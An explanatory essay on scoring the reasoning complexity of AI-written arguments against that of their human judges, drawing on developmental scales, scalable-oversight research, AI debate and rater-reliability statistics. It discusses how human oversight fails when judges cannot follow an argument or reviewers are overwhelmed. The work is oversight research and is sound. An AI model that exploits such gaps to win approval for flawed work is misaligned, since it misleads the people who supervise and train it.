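# Measuring the reasoning-complexity gap between AI arguments and their human overseers

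## What does it mean for an argument to be too complex for its judge?

Developmental psychologists have rules for scoring how complex a piece of reasoning is, whatever its subject. Bare assertions score low. Reasoning that links one cause to one effect scores higher, and reasoning that builds many such links into a system scores higher still. Near the top of the adult range, people compare and coordinate whole systems of ideas. The rules were developed on human speech and writing. People now have to check a great deal of work by AI systems, and the scores might also show when an AI's argument is too complex for the person who must judge it.

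For example, a town councillor might have to decide whether to build a flood wall after hearing two AI systems argue the question. One argues that the wall would hold back every flood up to the size that comes about once a century, and would cost less than the damage it would prevent. The other argues that dry land behind a wall attracts houses, and that insurers charge less where floods are rare, which attracts more houses, so the flood that finally tops the wall does far more damage. The councillor follows every sentence, but she treats the second argument as a few extra drawbacks, weighs them against the savings, and votes for the wall. She has missed that the savings were calculated from the houses standing there today, so the second argument changes the savings figure itself.

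Psychologists have measured something close to her trouble. Graeme Halford's team, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), gave people graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of each variable depends on the others, so that nobody can split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), and at the four-way level they made remarks like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford worried more about people who do not go back, who slip into a simplified version of the task and decide wrongly. That is roughly what the councillor did. (Halford's team counted variables that a person must relate at once, which is not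 what the developmental scales count. The study shows that a ceiling exists, without saying where hers would be on those scales.)

### Why the judge's understanding matters

Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. If the raters miss a flaw, training can reward it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe three levels of difficulty. At the first, people can demonstrate the task themselves. At the second, they can't do the task but can recognise when it is done well, as with a robot's backflip. At the third, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. Leike illustrated the same worry with two curves in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, showing that progress in AI raises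 the difficulty of the tasks AI can tackle but not of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate.

Supervision outside training has the same weakness. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written code without understanding it is meaningless. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert. If so, the complexity of individual arguments is only part of the problem, and maybe not the most urgent part.

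Research on this problem is usually called *scalable oversight*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques. They studied the problem using a method called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers bring in the experts (or an answer key) only at the end. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

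In *debate*, a method proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their toy example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange stays short because it follows only one line of dispute. In principle, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters, much as a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score.

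In practice the judge has to follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time. They also worry about arguments built on concepts that the judge cannot grasp, and they leave it as an empirical question whether people are good enough judges. Some recent results are encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read debates.

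### The gap as a subtraction

The *complexity gap* is the complexity score of an argument minus the score of the person judging it, with both scores on one scale:

$$\text{gap} = C_{\text{argument}} - C_{\text{judge}}$$

These scales use *orders of hierarchical complexity*, levels at which each action organises actions of the level below. *Introduction to the model of hierarchical complexity* (2008) lists fifteen orders. The four that matter most for adults are abstract (9), formal (10), systematic (11) and metasystematic (12). If the case against the flood wall scored 11 and the councillor's reasoning scored 10, the gap would be 1. If the gap were zero or less, she would be reasoning at or above the level of the argument.

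Orders can be ranked even if the steps between them are unequal, but subtracting them gives a meaningful gap size only if the steps are equal. Order 12 is above order 11, but the step between them may not equal the step from 10 to 11. If the steps are unequal, the sign of the gap still shows which order is higher, but a gap of 2 may not be twice as large as a gap of 1.

The term "complexity gap" comes from the study of management. In *How to bridge the complexity gap*, the developmental psychologist Dawson (2018) used it for the distance between what a job demands and how the person in it thinks. Dawson's team interviewed several hundred employees of a US federal agency about workplace problems with no correct solution, then scored the interviews and the agency's roles with the same system. The complexity of the roles rose in a straight line up the hierarchy. The employees' average score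 kept pace in the lower jobs, flattened from the middle levels, and then rose again but stayed well below the roles' scores. Dawson's organisation, Lectica, now sells this comparison to employers. In the idealised firm described in its *Role complexity*, senior roles run from 1135 to 1155 on Lectica's finer-grained scale, so a candidate who scored 1120 would be 15 points below that range. Lectica is describing its own product, and the evidence of predictive power it cites comes from general research on mental ability and hiring. The work is a precedent for scoring a demand and a person on one scale, but it provides little evidence about whether the difference predicts mistakes.

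The complexity gap is easy to confuse with other gaps defined in oversight research. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the chance of successful oversight from the capabilities of the overseer and the system, each expressed as an Elo score (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess). The complexity gap is between one argument and one reader, so it can be small even when the system is far more capable than the reader, because a very capable system can make a very simple argument. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight it gets. That gap can open through negligence or cost even when everyone involved fully understands the research.

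### What complexity is not

An argument can be long without being too complex for its judge. The flood records of forty streets, for example, fill many pages, but a reader can take them one street at a time. Psychologists call the amount of information in a task its *horizontal* complexity, and distinguish it from the number of levels at which the task organises that information. In research on teaching, *Learning English as a Foreign Language Writing Skills in Collaborative Settings* makes a similar distinction between a list of new words, which a pupil can learn separately, and a piece of writing, whose elements all interact.

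Technical vocabulary is also separate from complexity. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics: a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still check that inference. The case against the flood wall contains no word that a newspaper would need to explain, but its structure is harder to follow.

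Missing knowledge is a different problem from complexity. The holidaymaker who favours Bali because nobody has mentioned the passport lacks a single fact that one sentence could supply, whereas the councillor already had all the facts.

Difficulty is the property people most often confuse with complexity. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, place complexity in the task and its circumstances, and difficulty in the person's experience of them. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head is very difficult but not at all complex in the developmental sense. Conversely, a hydrologist who has watched a dozen towns build behind their flood walls may recognise the insurance-and-housing loop as one familiar pattern and find a complex argument about it easy. Beckmann and Goode describe this effect, in which prior knowledge lets people treat several pieces of information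 as a single chunk. It is a problem for measuring the complexity gap, because a judge with a modest general score might still evaluate arguments in their own field well.

Finally, an argument's complexity does not determine whether it is correct. "The wall held last year, so it will hold every year" is simple and false. The argument about houses and insurance is more complex and may well be true, but if the town bans building on the floodplain, it is false and just as complex. So a judge cannot use the gap to decide which debater to believe. At most, the gap could be a reason to put less trust in this judge's verdict on this argument.

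### Three links, and the statistics for testing them

Even that warning holds only if the score is accurate for both the argument and the judge, and if the difference between their scores predicts errors of judgement. No study appears to have scored AI arguments and their human judges on the same developmental scale, so the evidence for each condition has to come from separate sources, mostly research unrelated to AI oversight.

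*Reliability* is consistency. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams every time for the same bag of flour is reliable, even if the bag weighs 450. With human raters the question is whether two people who score the same text give it the same number, and a common measure is *weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements between raters more heavily, often by the square of the distance between their scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters score ten texts, and each gives four texts a 10, four an 11 and two a 12. They agree on eight texts. If each of the other two gets a 10 from one rater and an 11 from the other, weighted kappa with squared distances is 0.82. If each gets a 10 and a 12 instead, it is 0.29.

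The gap is less reliable than either score because subtraction combines the errors of both. If each score has a standard error of half an order, and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.7. A measured gap of 1 would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −0.4 to 2.4.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines *validity* as whether an instrument captures what its makers claim it captures. As evidence of validity, the score should agree with other measures of the same thing and should not simply follow measures of something else. Raters who always gave longer texts higher scores, for example, could agree closely with each other and still be measuring length. The score should also predict relevant outcomes. The third link is a predictive claim of this kind, and one could test it by checking whether judges err more often on arguments that score further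 above them.

The *Rasch model* is a way to get people and tasks onto one scale in the first place. It starts from a record of who succeeded at what, and gives each person an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* such that

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A person whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance rises to 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and falls to 12% for someone two units below. (When a judge picks between two answers, guessing gives 50%, so a debate experiment would need a version of the model with a floor.) The formula depends only on the difference between θ and *b*, which makes it attractive for measuring a gap by subtraction. AI researchers already use the wider family of such models, item response theory, to study benchmarks, as in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). But the *b* of an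 argument, estimated from judges' successes and failures, would measure how hard the argument is to judge. Whether *b* rises with the argument's complexity score is the same question as the third link.

The last term is *measurement invariance*, the condition that a score means the same thing in two groups, here human and machine authors. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare its absence to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Formally, if ξ is the true level and X the score, the distribution of X given ξ must not depend on which group the author belongs to. In the simple linear case they write a score as

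$$X = \alpha + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

where α is a fixed offset, λ is how strongly the score responds to the true level, and ε is noise. Suppose λ is the same for people and machines but α is not, perhaps because raters give credit for the polished connecting phrases that language models produce at every level. Comparisons among AI arguments would still come out right on average. The complexity gap would not, because it subtracts a human's score from a machine's, and the difference between the two offsets would go straight into the answer.

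Psychometric tests designed for people can give misleading results when used on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers also lacked the structure found in human samples, even where the usual check of internal consistency gave good results. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores did not match the models' behaviour on practical tasks, and sometimes ran opposite to it. These failures may not carry over to complexity ratings, because the tests have a model answer set questions, whereas a complexity rater reads an argument the model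 has written.

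## How do the scales score an argument?

The *Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, developed by the psychologist Michael Commons and his collaborators, is a theory about tasks. It applies to people and their arguments only through the tasks they complete. In *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005) place an action one order above other actions if it meets three conditions: its definition refers to those lower actions, it organises them, and the organisation is new and non-arbitrary, so carrying out the lower actions in an arbitrary sequence is not enough.

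Commons and colleagues give the example of 3 × (4 + 1). A child can practise adding and multiplying separately, but working out the whole expression means doing both in the order it fixes. Adding first gives 15, whereas multiplying first would give 13. The action that coordinates adding and multiplying is therefore one order above them. Commons and colleagues point out that someone can also reach 15 by adding alone (5 + 5 + 5, say), which is an action of the lower order, so a rater who sees only the answer cannot score it.

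Commons and colleagues measure horizontal complexity separately, in bits, with one bit for each yes-or-no question a task requires. Finding out whether a penny came up heads takes 1 bit. Finding out how two pennies landed takes 2 bits, as does finding out which number a four-sided top landed on (is the number even? If so, is it a 2?).

A person's *stage* is the highest order of task that the person completes. If $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of tasks, S is the person attempting them and h(A) is the order of task A, then

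$$\text{stage}(S, \mathcal{A}) = \max\{\,h(A) : A \in \mathcal{A} \text{ and } S \text{ completes } A\,\}$$

This definition gives no partial credit, and the result depends on which tasks are in the set. Someone given no task above order 10 cannot score 11. Commons and colleagues therefore recommend using several tasks of different orders, from more than one subject. They also cite work by the developmental psychologist Kurt Fischer in which people given a task above their stage performed below that stage. They think examples or prompts, on the other hand, probably lower a task's demand by a whole order. An overseer who explains a verdict in two lines could easily score too low.

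The manual is inconsistent on whether one score per person is enough. Commons and colleagues write in one place that it is normal for stage to differ between task areas, but in another they predict that people generally perform uniformly across domains. This matters for measuring the complexity gap because, if stage varies by subject, an interview about a quarrel at work is a poor guide to how the same person will handle an argument about flood insurance.

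### The orders and their names

Fischer's theory of *skill levels* has the same sequence of levels as the Commons model, but the names describe what a person is combining. A child works with representations of things, people and events. Abstractions, such as fairness or risk, come later, and some adults go on to develop principles that organise whole systems of abstractions. Within each tier, a person first handles single concepts, then relates one to another (a *mapping*), then coordinates several at once (a *system*). Coordinating whole systems produces the first single concept of the next tier.

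| Order | Commons's name | Fischer's name | Concepts | How they are joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Concrete | Representational systems | Representations | System |
| 9 | Abstract | Single abstractions | Abstractions | Single element |
| 10 | Formal | Abstract mappings | Abstractions | Mapping |
| 11 | Systematic | Abstract systems | Abstractions | System |
| 12 | Metasystematic | Single principles | Principles | Single element |

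In the manual's descriptions, children at the concrete order judge whether a deal is fair by the simple outcome for each person, with no notion of a going rate. At the abstract order, people talk about traits, stereotypes and "everyone in my group". In formal reasoning, they use "if ... then" statements and appeal to evidence. The manual's example of systematic reasoning is the argument that relationships depend on trust, that making promises is one way to build it, and that it is generally better to make promises than not, even though people can't always keep them.

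The numbering of the orders differs between publications. Commons and colleagues count from 0, for a machine doing arithmetic on ones and zeros, up to 14. Later versions of the model insert an order near the bottom, which raises the number of every order above it by one, so "stage 11" in a recent paper may mean formal reasoning, which is order 10 in the table.

### From a text to a number

Two sets of scoring rules are both called the *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System*. One is in the Commons group's manual. The other is Dawson's. Dawson, a colleague of both Commons and Fischer, measured the gap between federal employees and their jobs.

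Dawson's raters first divide a text into complete arguments, each with a claim and reasons for it. "I'm against the wall" can't be scored because it gives no reasons. In each argument, the raters look for the most abstract concepts that the reasoning relies on. Risk, for example, is more abstract than a house, which one can point to, and a rule for deciding which risks a council may impose is more abstract still. Then the raters work out whether the argument states those concepts one at a time, makes one depend on another, or coordinates several that depend on each other. The kind of concept and this logical form together determine the argument's order, and the text's score is the average over all its arguments. Dempsey's *The Lectical Scale* reports that the human raters in Dawson's first study of computer scoring placed each text within a third of an order, as early transitional, late transitional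 or consolidated.

The same three logical forms recur in every tier, so form alone is not enough to score an argument. An eight-year-old in the Commons group's samples explains that a cousin threw a toy somewhere, so it must have landed in a gutter or in the street. This remark is a mapping because it joins one event to another, and "people who feel protected take fewer precautions" is also a mapping because it joins one abstraction to another. Commons and colleagues place the child's remark at order 7, on the way to 8, while the remark about precautions would be order 10. Orders 9, 10 and 11 all use abstractions, so the presence of abstractions is not enough to score a text either.

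Dawson and Heikkinen's *Identifying within-level differences in leadership decision making* (2009) describes three layers in a text. The outermost is content, which includes the text's views, vocabulary and length. Beneath that is what they call surface structure, such as how mature or egocentric the reasoning is. Most older developmental tests scored this layer, which varies a lot from subject to subject. Dawson's raters try to disregard both and score the core structure, meaning how abstract the concepts are and how complexly the argument organises them. This lets them use the same rules for essays on ethics, physics and management.

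### One argument at four orders

The following four versions of the case against the flood wall are illustrations written to fit the rules, and no trained rater has scored them. All four reach the same conclusion. Here is the argument at order 9:

> The town should not build the wall. It is a false economy. This council has always stood for responsibility, and everyone here values safety.

A rater can score this argument because it gives reasons for its claim. Its most abstract concepts are economy, responsibility and safety, and nothing connects them. Removing the sentence about the council would not make the rest of the argument stronger or weaker. Because these concepts are single abstractions, the argument scores 9.

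At order 10, the argument might go like this:

> The town should not build the wall. If people feel protected, they take fewer precautions, and the fewer precautions they take, the more damage a flood does when it gets through.

The concepts are no more abstract than before, but they are now variables that can increase or decrease, and each depends on the one before it. This makes the argument a mapping, so it scores 10. Extending the chain from two links to six would add only horizontal complexity and wouldn't raise the score, because the argument would still move from one variable to the next. Listing separate causes side by side wouldn't raise it either. For example, one speaker said that intimacy needs respect for each other's wishes and also teamwork. Commons and colleagues score this remark as formal, though on its way to systematic, because the speaker lists the conditions without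 explaining how they fit together.

The order 11 version is close to the argument that the councillor misread:

> The town should not build the wall on the present figures. Flood damage depends on how often floods come and how much property they reach. The wall would make floods rarer, but that would also make insurance cheaper and the land more attractive, so more houses would be built behind it. The council calculated its savings as if the number of houses would stay the same.

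Here damage depends on how often floods happen and how many houses are in their path. The wall reduces the first but increases the second, because people build more houses where floods are rare. The argument scores 11 because it coordinates several abstractions as a system.

Order 12 needs more than one system:

> Both cases are consistent, but the engineers work out what a wall does to the river while assuming the town stays the same, and the planners work out what cheap land does to the town while assuming the river stays the same. A safeguard should therefore be judged together with the behaviour it encourages. The town should make one decision about the wall, the building rules and the insurance terms, rather than deciding on the wall separately.

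The engineers' case and the planners' case are each a system. The arguer compares how the two are structured, identifies the same omission in both, and derives a single principle for combining them. The argument scores 12 because this principle organises systems, whereas the earlier versions organised variables. A strict rater might score it just below 12 because neither system is described in much detail.

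### Average or highest?

The Commons group's raters would treat a text containing all these arguments differently from how Dawson's raters would. The Commons raters number the individual statements and then look for ones that combine into higher-order statements. Two abstract statements may combine into a formal one, two formal statements into a system, and two systems into a metasystem. The score comes from the most integrative statement, usually the concluding one. Commons and colleagues argue that every higher-order statement must contain lower-order ones, so counting those would distort the score.

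Suppose a debater adds five order 10 arguments to the order 11 argument about the wall. Dawson's raters would average the six and get about 10.2, whereas the Commons group's raters would give the text an 11. An average seems reasonable for describing how a person usually reasons. But if the debate depends on the order 11 argument, the judge needs to follow that argument, and following the five easier ones doesn't help. Scoring the argument by its highest point and the judge by an average would be a mistake, because subtracting one score from the other would then show a gap even between a text and its own author.

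The Commons group's rules also differ in how they treat conclusions. Raters score a statement only if it comes with a justification, because people sometimes adopt a conclusion from reasoning of a higher order than they can produce themselves. Commons and colleagues call this *downward assimilation*. Raters then check whether the conclusion is correct by the standards of the stage the speaker is using. They count an assertion that meets those standards as a hit and one that doesn't as a false alarm, and rejecting a claim can likewise be right or wrong. The scores therefore depend partly on correctness, but the test is whether the reasoning works at its own level, which is a weaker requirement than truth.

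The manual scores people between two stages using a series of transition steps, each worth a fifth of an order. A speaker at the systematic stage who sees two systems and alternates between them without combining them scores 11.6. The steps make the scale finer, but they rely heavily on the rater's judgment. In one sample, an adult in therapy reminds herself that John doesn't talk much about love. Commons and colleagues score this as systematic with a first step towards metasystematic, because she is giving up blame and taking a perspective on John's view of love. The rest of her session may support that reading, but in the printed sample most of the complexity is in their commentary rather than in what she says.

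### Quarter levels and mottos

Dawson's later *Lectical Scale* divides each level into four phases. Whole levels are too coarse for most practical purposes because, according to Dawson and Heikkinen, the vast majority of adults fall within six or seven neighbouring phases, less than two levels. They write the phases as 10:1 to 12:4 and illustrate the upper ones with two consultants, Sonya and Maria, who took the same written test. Each played a middle manager whose new supervisor wants to encourage collaboration by changing the seating plan, which has upset the staff.

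The two answers have little in common on the surface. Sonya would assemble a team of managers and employees to plan the change together. Maria would ask to meet with the supervisor, learn what he wants, and try to become a partner in his thinking while keeping her staff's trust. Both answers score 11:3, a phase that requires at least two separate, well-elaborated systems of ideas. Dawson and Heikkinen say that both women's full answers contain them, though they later remark that only one area in each answer is clearly a level 11 system. They would expect an 11:4 answer to contain many such systems and to mention others without explaining them. They suspect that some readers who know developmental theory would rank Sonya above Maria for being more inclusive, which would be a judgement of content.

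Level 12 requires the writer to integrate at least two of those systems. Someone moving into it might notice that the organisation allows a supervisor to demand sweeping change in her first week, and that this limits everyone else in particular ways. Both women seem to know that this integration is wanted. Maria writes of the need to "align the process, structure, and people", and Sonya lists organisational, group and individual factors. Dawson and Heikkinen call these phrases mottos and give no credit for them, because each woman goes on to discuss the areas separately.

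The same rule would apply to a fifth version of the flood-wall argument: "The town needs a holistic approach that aligns engineering, planning and community." This version mentions integrating the three but doesn't integrate them, so it would belong nearer to order 9 than to order 12. The rule also casts doubt on the Commons group's own example of metasystematic reasoning, a single sentence to the effect that contracts and promises express mutual trust, "which coordinates human relations". The sentence leaves out the systems that this principle is supposed to coordinate. On its own it is hard to distinguish from a slogan, and Dawson's raters might well not give it a 12. Two raters can therefore use the same names for the orders and still disagree about how much a writer has to spell out.

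Lectical Scale scores are now numbers, with 100 points to a level and 25 to a phase. Dempsey, an enthusiast for the scale, gives examples of texts at 872 (phase 8c), 986 (late in level 9) and 1137 (phase 11b). A computer produces these scores from the words in a text and the levels at which those words usually appear. Dempsey advises allowing for an error of about 10 points either way and adds that differences in quality are usually detectable only between phases. The candidate who scored 1120 for a job that starts at 1135 fell short by 15 points, which is only slightly more than that margin of error.

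### Integrative complexity counts something else

*Integrative complexity* grew out of research on personality and cognitive style, and political psychologists have used it widely on speeches and letters. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) defines it by two properties. *Differentiation* means seeing more than one dimension of an issue, or taking more than one perspective on it. *Integration* means connecting those dimensions, for example by describing a trade-off. Integration requires differentiation, since there would otherwise be nothing to connect.

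The scale runs from 1 to 7. According to *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (2009), first printed in 1992, a text scores 1 if it has neither distinct dimensions nor connections between them. It scores 3 if it has at least two distinct dimensions but doesn't connect them, and 5 if it explains a connection, such as a conflict between goals or an interaction between causes. A 7 requires a general principle that accounts for the connections and may also show where they stop holding. Raters use 2, 4 and 6 when a text only implies what the next score requires.

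The practice paragraphs for new scorers in the University of British Columbia (UBC)'s *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* show how these definitions apply. A paragraph cannot score above 3 without some integration, however many differentiations it contains. Several reasons for one opinion don't count as differentiation, so a writer who lists reasons for finding an island pleasant gets no credit for the list. Cause and effect in one direction doesn't count as integration. A paragraph in which irritation with Tennyson's admirers has changed the writer's opinion officially scores 2, because the opinion has not changed the admirers in turn. Another paragraph seems a perfect example of a 1 but scores 3 because its last sentence calls a situation both "hopeless" and "highly explosive", which UBC treats as two distinct opinions.

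These rules can rank two arguments in the opposite order from the developmental scales. The remark "The wall would be good for safety but bad for the view" has two unconnected dimensions of judgement, so its integrative complexity should be 3. It states its concepts one at a time, so it would score about 9 on the developmental scales. The order 10 argument, that protected people take fewer precautions and so suffer more damage, follows a single line of cause and effect, and would probably get a 1 for integrative complexity, or a 2 from a generous scorer. No formula could convert one score into the other, because integrative complexity would have to fall between orders 9 and 10 and then rise for the order 11 version, which contains a trade-off and should score about 5.

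The two traditions also make different assumptions about people. Suedfeld and colleagues say that early complexity theorists described four stages of normal development, and that their successors replaced the stages with a continuum. Integrative complexity researchers have mostly set aside whether people have a stable level. They study the complexity someone shows on a particular occasion, which can change with fatigue, stress, the audience and whether the person has to answer for the decision. Writing tends to score higher than speech, and planned material tends to score higher than quick responses. Comparing a polished AI argument with a judge's unprepared spoken reasons would therefore tend to exaggerate the gap, so a fair comparison would have to give the judge time to write.

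### Kegan stages and the person behind the text

The psychologist Robert Kegan's theory describes how people make sense of their experience. Its central distinction is between what a person is *subject* to, meaning assumptions that shape their view without their noticing, and what they can treat as an *object*, to examine and perhaps change. Berger, in *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*, gives the example of Jan, a senior executive who was furious with employees for phoning their doctors or nannies during working hours. Jan had learned her idea of loyalty from a mentor more than thirty years earlier, and she judged everyone else by it without ever having examined it. With a coach's help, she began to write her own definition.

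Berger describes four forms of mind in adults. People with a *self-sovereign* mind (Kegan's stage 2) focus on their own perspective and needs. Those with a *socialized* mind (3) have taken in the perspectives of others and find it hard to form views without them. Those with a *self-authored* mind (4) have their own system of values and use it to settle conflicts. People with a *self-transforming* mind (5), who are very rare, can see that their own system is partial, as all such systems are. Four measurable substages lie between each form and the next.

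The standard measure is the *Subject-Object Interview*, which lasts 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewer lets the person choose a recent experience, then keeps asking what was most important about it, what was hardest, or what was most at risk. This probing is necessary because each form includes the earlier ones. A self-authored person still has a socialized side, and an interviewer who stops too soon may hear only that. A trained scorer then reads the transcript for its structure, such as whose perspectives the person can take and what they hold themselves responsible for, so two people who describe the same quarrel with a boss can get different scores.

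A person's order on Kegan's scale does not depend on how many variables they can coordinate in an argument about flood walls. Jan may have been excellent at budgets. Even so, a table published by Lectica, Dawson's organisation, places Kegan's third, fourth and fifth orders beside levels 10, 11 and 12 of its own scale. The table matches two descriptions of development and cannot replace a score of the judge's reasoning about the subject in dispute, so it does not show that a self-authored judge has no gap to an argument at order 11.

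Because the interview is slow and needs a trained scorer, researchers have also used sentence-completion tests, in which people finish short openings in their own words. The best known are Jane Loevinger's, with 36 openings, and Susanne Cook-Greuter's. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) point out that neither was designed to assess Kegan's stages directly, and they wrote a 20-item test for that purpose. It covers ten situations from the interview, such as conflict, success and loss. Each appears once in the first person and once about somebody else, in case people reveal more when they aren't writing about themselves. Raters read all 20 answers together and assign a stage or a point halfway between two stages.

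Xiao and colleagues do not offer the test as a full substitute for the interview, and they treat a stage as a property of the response rather than a stable trait of the respondent. Lectica, which is more sceptical of the format, leaves sentence-completion tests out of its comparison table on the ground that research has shown they measure a different dimension from tests in Piaget's tradition. If that also holds for the new test, a "stage 4" from completed sentences may not be the same result as a "stage 4" from an interview, and only the interview result belongs in Lectica's table. A debate transcript contains neither an interview nor completed sentences, so neither procedure could score the AI's side of the gap as it stands.

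## How reliable and valid are the scores for human text?

The scoring rules leave much to the rater's judgment. For example, raters must decide how fully a writer has to describe two systems before a remark about both of them scores a 12. If trained raters answer such questions differently, the measured complexity gap will depend on who did the scoring.

### How closely raters agree

Most of the evidence comes from Dawson's own research group. In one exercise, four raters scored the same 112 texts. Correlations between their scores ranged from .95 to .98, and their scores fell within half an order of each other for 80% to 97% of the texts.

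Those figures are high, but "within half an order" is a lenient standard when the gap of interest may be a single order. Suppose one rater scores a debater's argument 11 and the judge's own reasoning 10, a gap of 1, while a second rater scores both at 10.5, a gap of zero. By this standard the raters agree on both texts, even though only the first found a gap.

Chance also produces a lot of agreement by this standard. Two people scoring at random on a scale with half-order steps from 7 to 12 would land within half an order of each other about 26% of the time. But most adults fall within less than two levels, or roughly four of those steps. Two people scoring at random across four steps would agree about 63% of the time, so 80% agreement means much less for a group of adults than for a group that includes small children.

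In *Layers of Structure*, Dawson studied how experts arrive at their scores. Eight experienced raters thought aloud as they scored up to 42 interview passages. Six used the Commons group's HCSS (Dawson co-wrote an early version), and two used older systems for scoring moral reasoning and ideas about the good life. Pairs of HCSS raters agreed within half an order 78.5% of the time on average (range 64% to 89%), and within a full order 98% of the time. Dawson warns that the conversational format may have made the raters more likely to agree.

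These percentages allow a rough estimate of the error in a single score. If raters' errors follow a bell curve and they round to the nearest half order, agreement of 78.5% implies a standard error of about 0.43 of an order for one rater. The best figure from the 112 texts, 97%, implies about 0.24. A measured gap of one order would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2 with the larger error, and from 0.3 to 1.7 with the smaller. Averaging two raters' scores for each text would narrow the first range to about 0.2 to 1.8, provided the raters don't make the same mistakes. A gap of one order is therefore near the limit of what a single good rater can detect, and a gap of half an order is too small to detect.

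Raters can also reach the same score for different reasons. In one passage, a man says life would be "richer with education" because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight raters scored this as formal, or order 10. One HCSS rater first thought "richer" meant having more money, which would be a concrete idea. She then noticed the connection with open-mindedness and counted two abstract variables in a logical relation. A rater trained in the older systems noticed instead that the speaker saw education as adding things to a life rather than transforming it.

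The rules require raters to work from the structure of the argument, but even the HCSS raters didn't always do so. Dawson reports that some of the most experienced ones had become a bit "lazy" and relied on surface features that usually accompany a given structure. This shortcut works only if those features also accompany that structure in the texts they are scoring.

### Why the spread of the sample matters

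Researchers on integrative complexity usually expect a new scorer to reach a correlation of at least .80 or .85 with an expert. Murray's *A Response to an Examination of the STAGES Scoring System* reports that the critic Merckoll puts the accepted standard for sentence-completion tests of ego development, such as Loevinger's, at 85% exact agreement. Exact agreement is stricter than agreement within half an order, but the two aren't directly comparable, because exact agreement depends on how wide the stages are and how many answers fall into the most common one.

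The HCSS correlations of .95 and above look better than integrative complexity's .85, but a correlation between raters depends on how much the texts differ from each other:

$$r = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

If *r* is .96, real differences between the texts account for 96% of the variance in scores and error accounts for the other 4%. In a group with half the spread, the true variance would fall to a quarter, from .96 to .24, while the error variance would stay at .04. The correlation would then be .24/.28, or about .86, even though the raters were just as careful. Dawson's moral-judgement samples include people aged 5 to 86, and a five-year-old's reasoning is easy to rank below a professor's. Integrative complexity researchers mostly compare adults with other adults, so their raters may be just as good as Dawson's even if their correlations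 are lower.

The same caution applies to the Rasch analysis that Dawson's group ran on 602 moral-judgement performances, which gave a reliability of .97. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to distinguish about eight levels across the whole sample. If the sample covered six orders, as Dawson's life-span samples do, each level would be about three-quarters of an order wide. Dawson and Heikkinen claim that the later Lectical scoring is more precise, reliable to within a quarter of a level. But they say in one place that the assessments reliably distinguish 8 to 10 adult phases, and in another that the scoring distinguishes 12.

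### Agreement with other stage systems

The main evidence of validity is that hierarchical complexity scores agree with scores from older stage systems, especially psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's system for moral reasoning. Kohlberg's interviewers posed dilemmas, such as whether a boy called Joe should hand over his savings when his father demands them. Raters then matched each person's reasons to examples in a manual. The HCSS doesn't use such matching, so the two methods could have given very different results.

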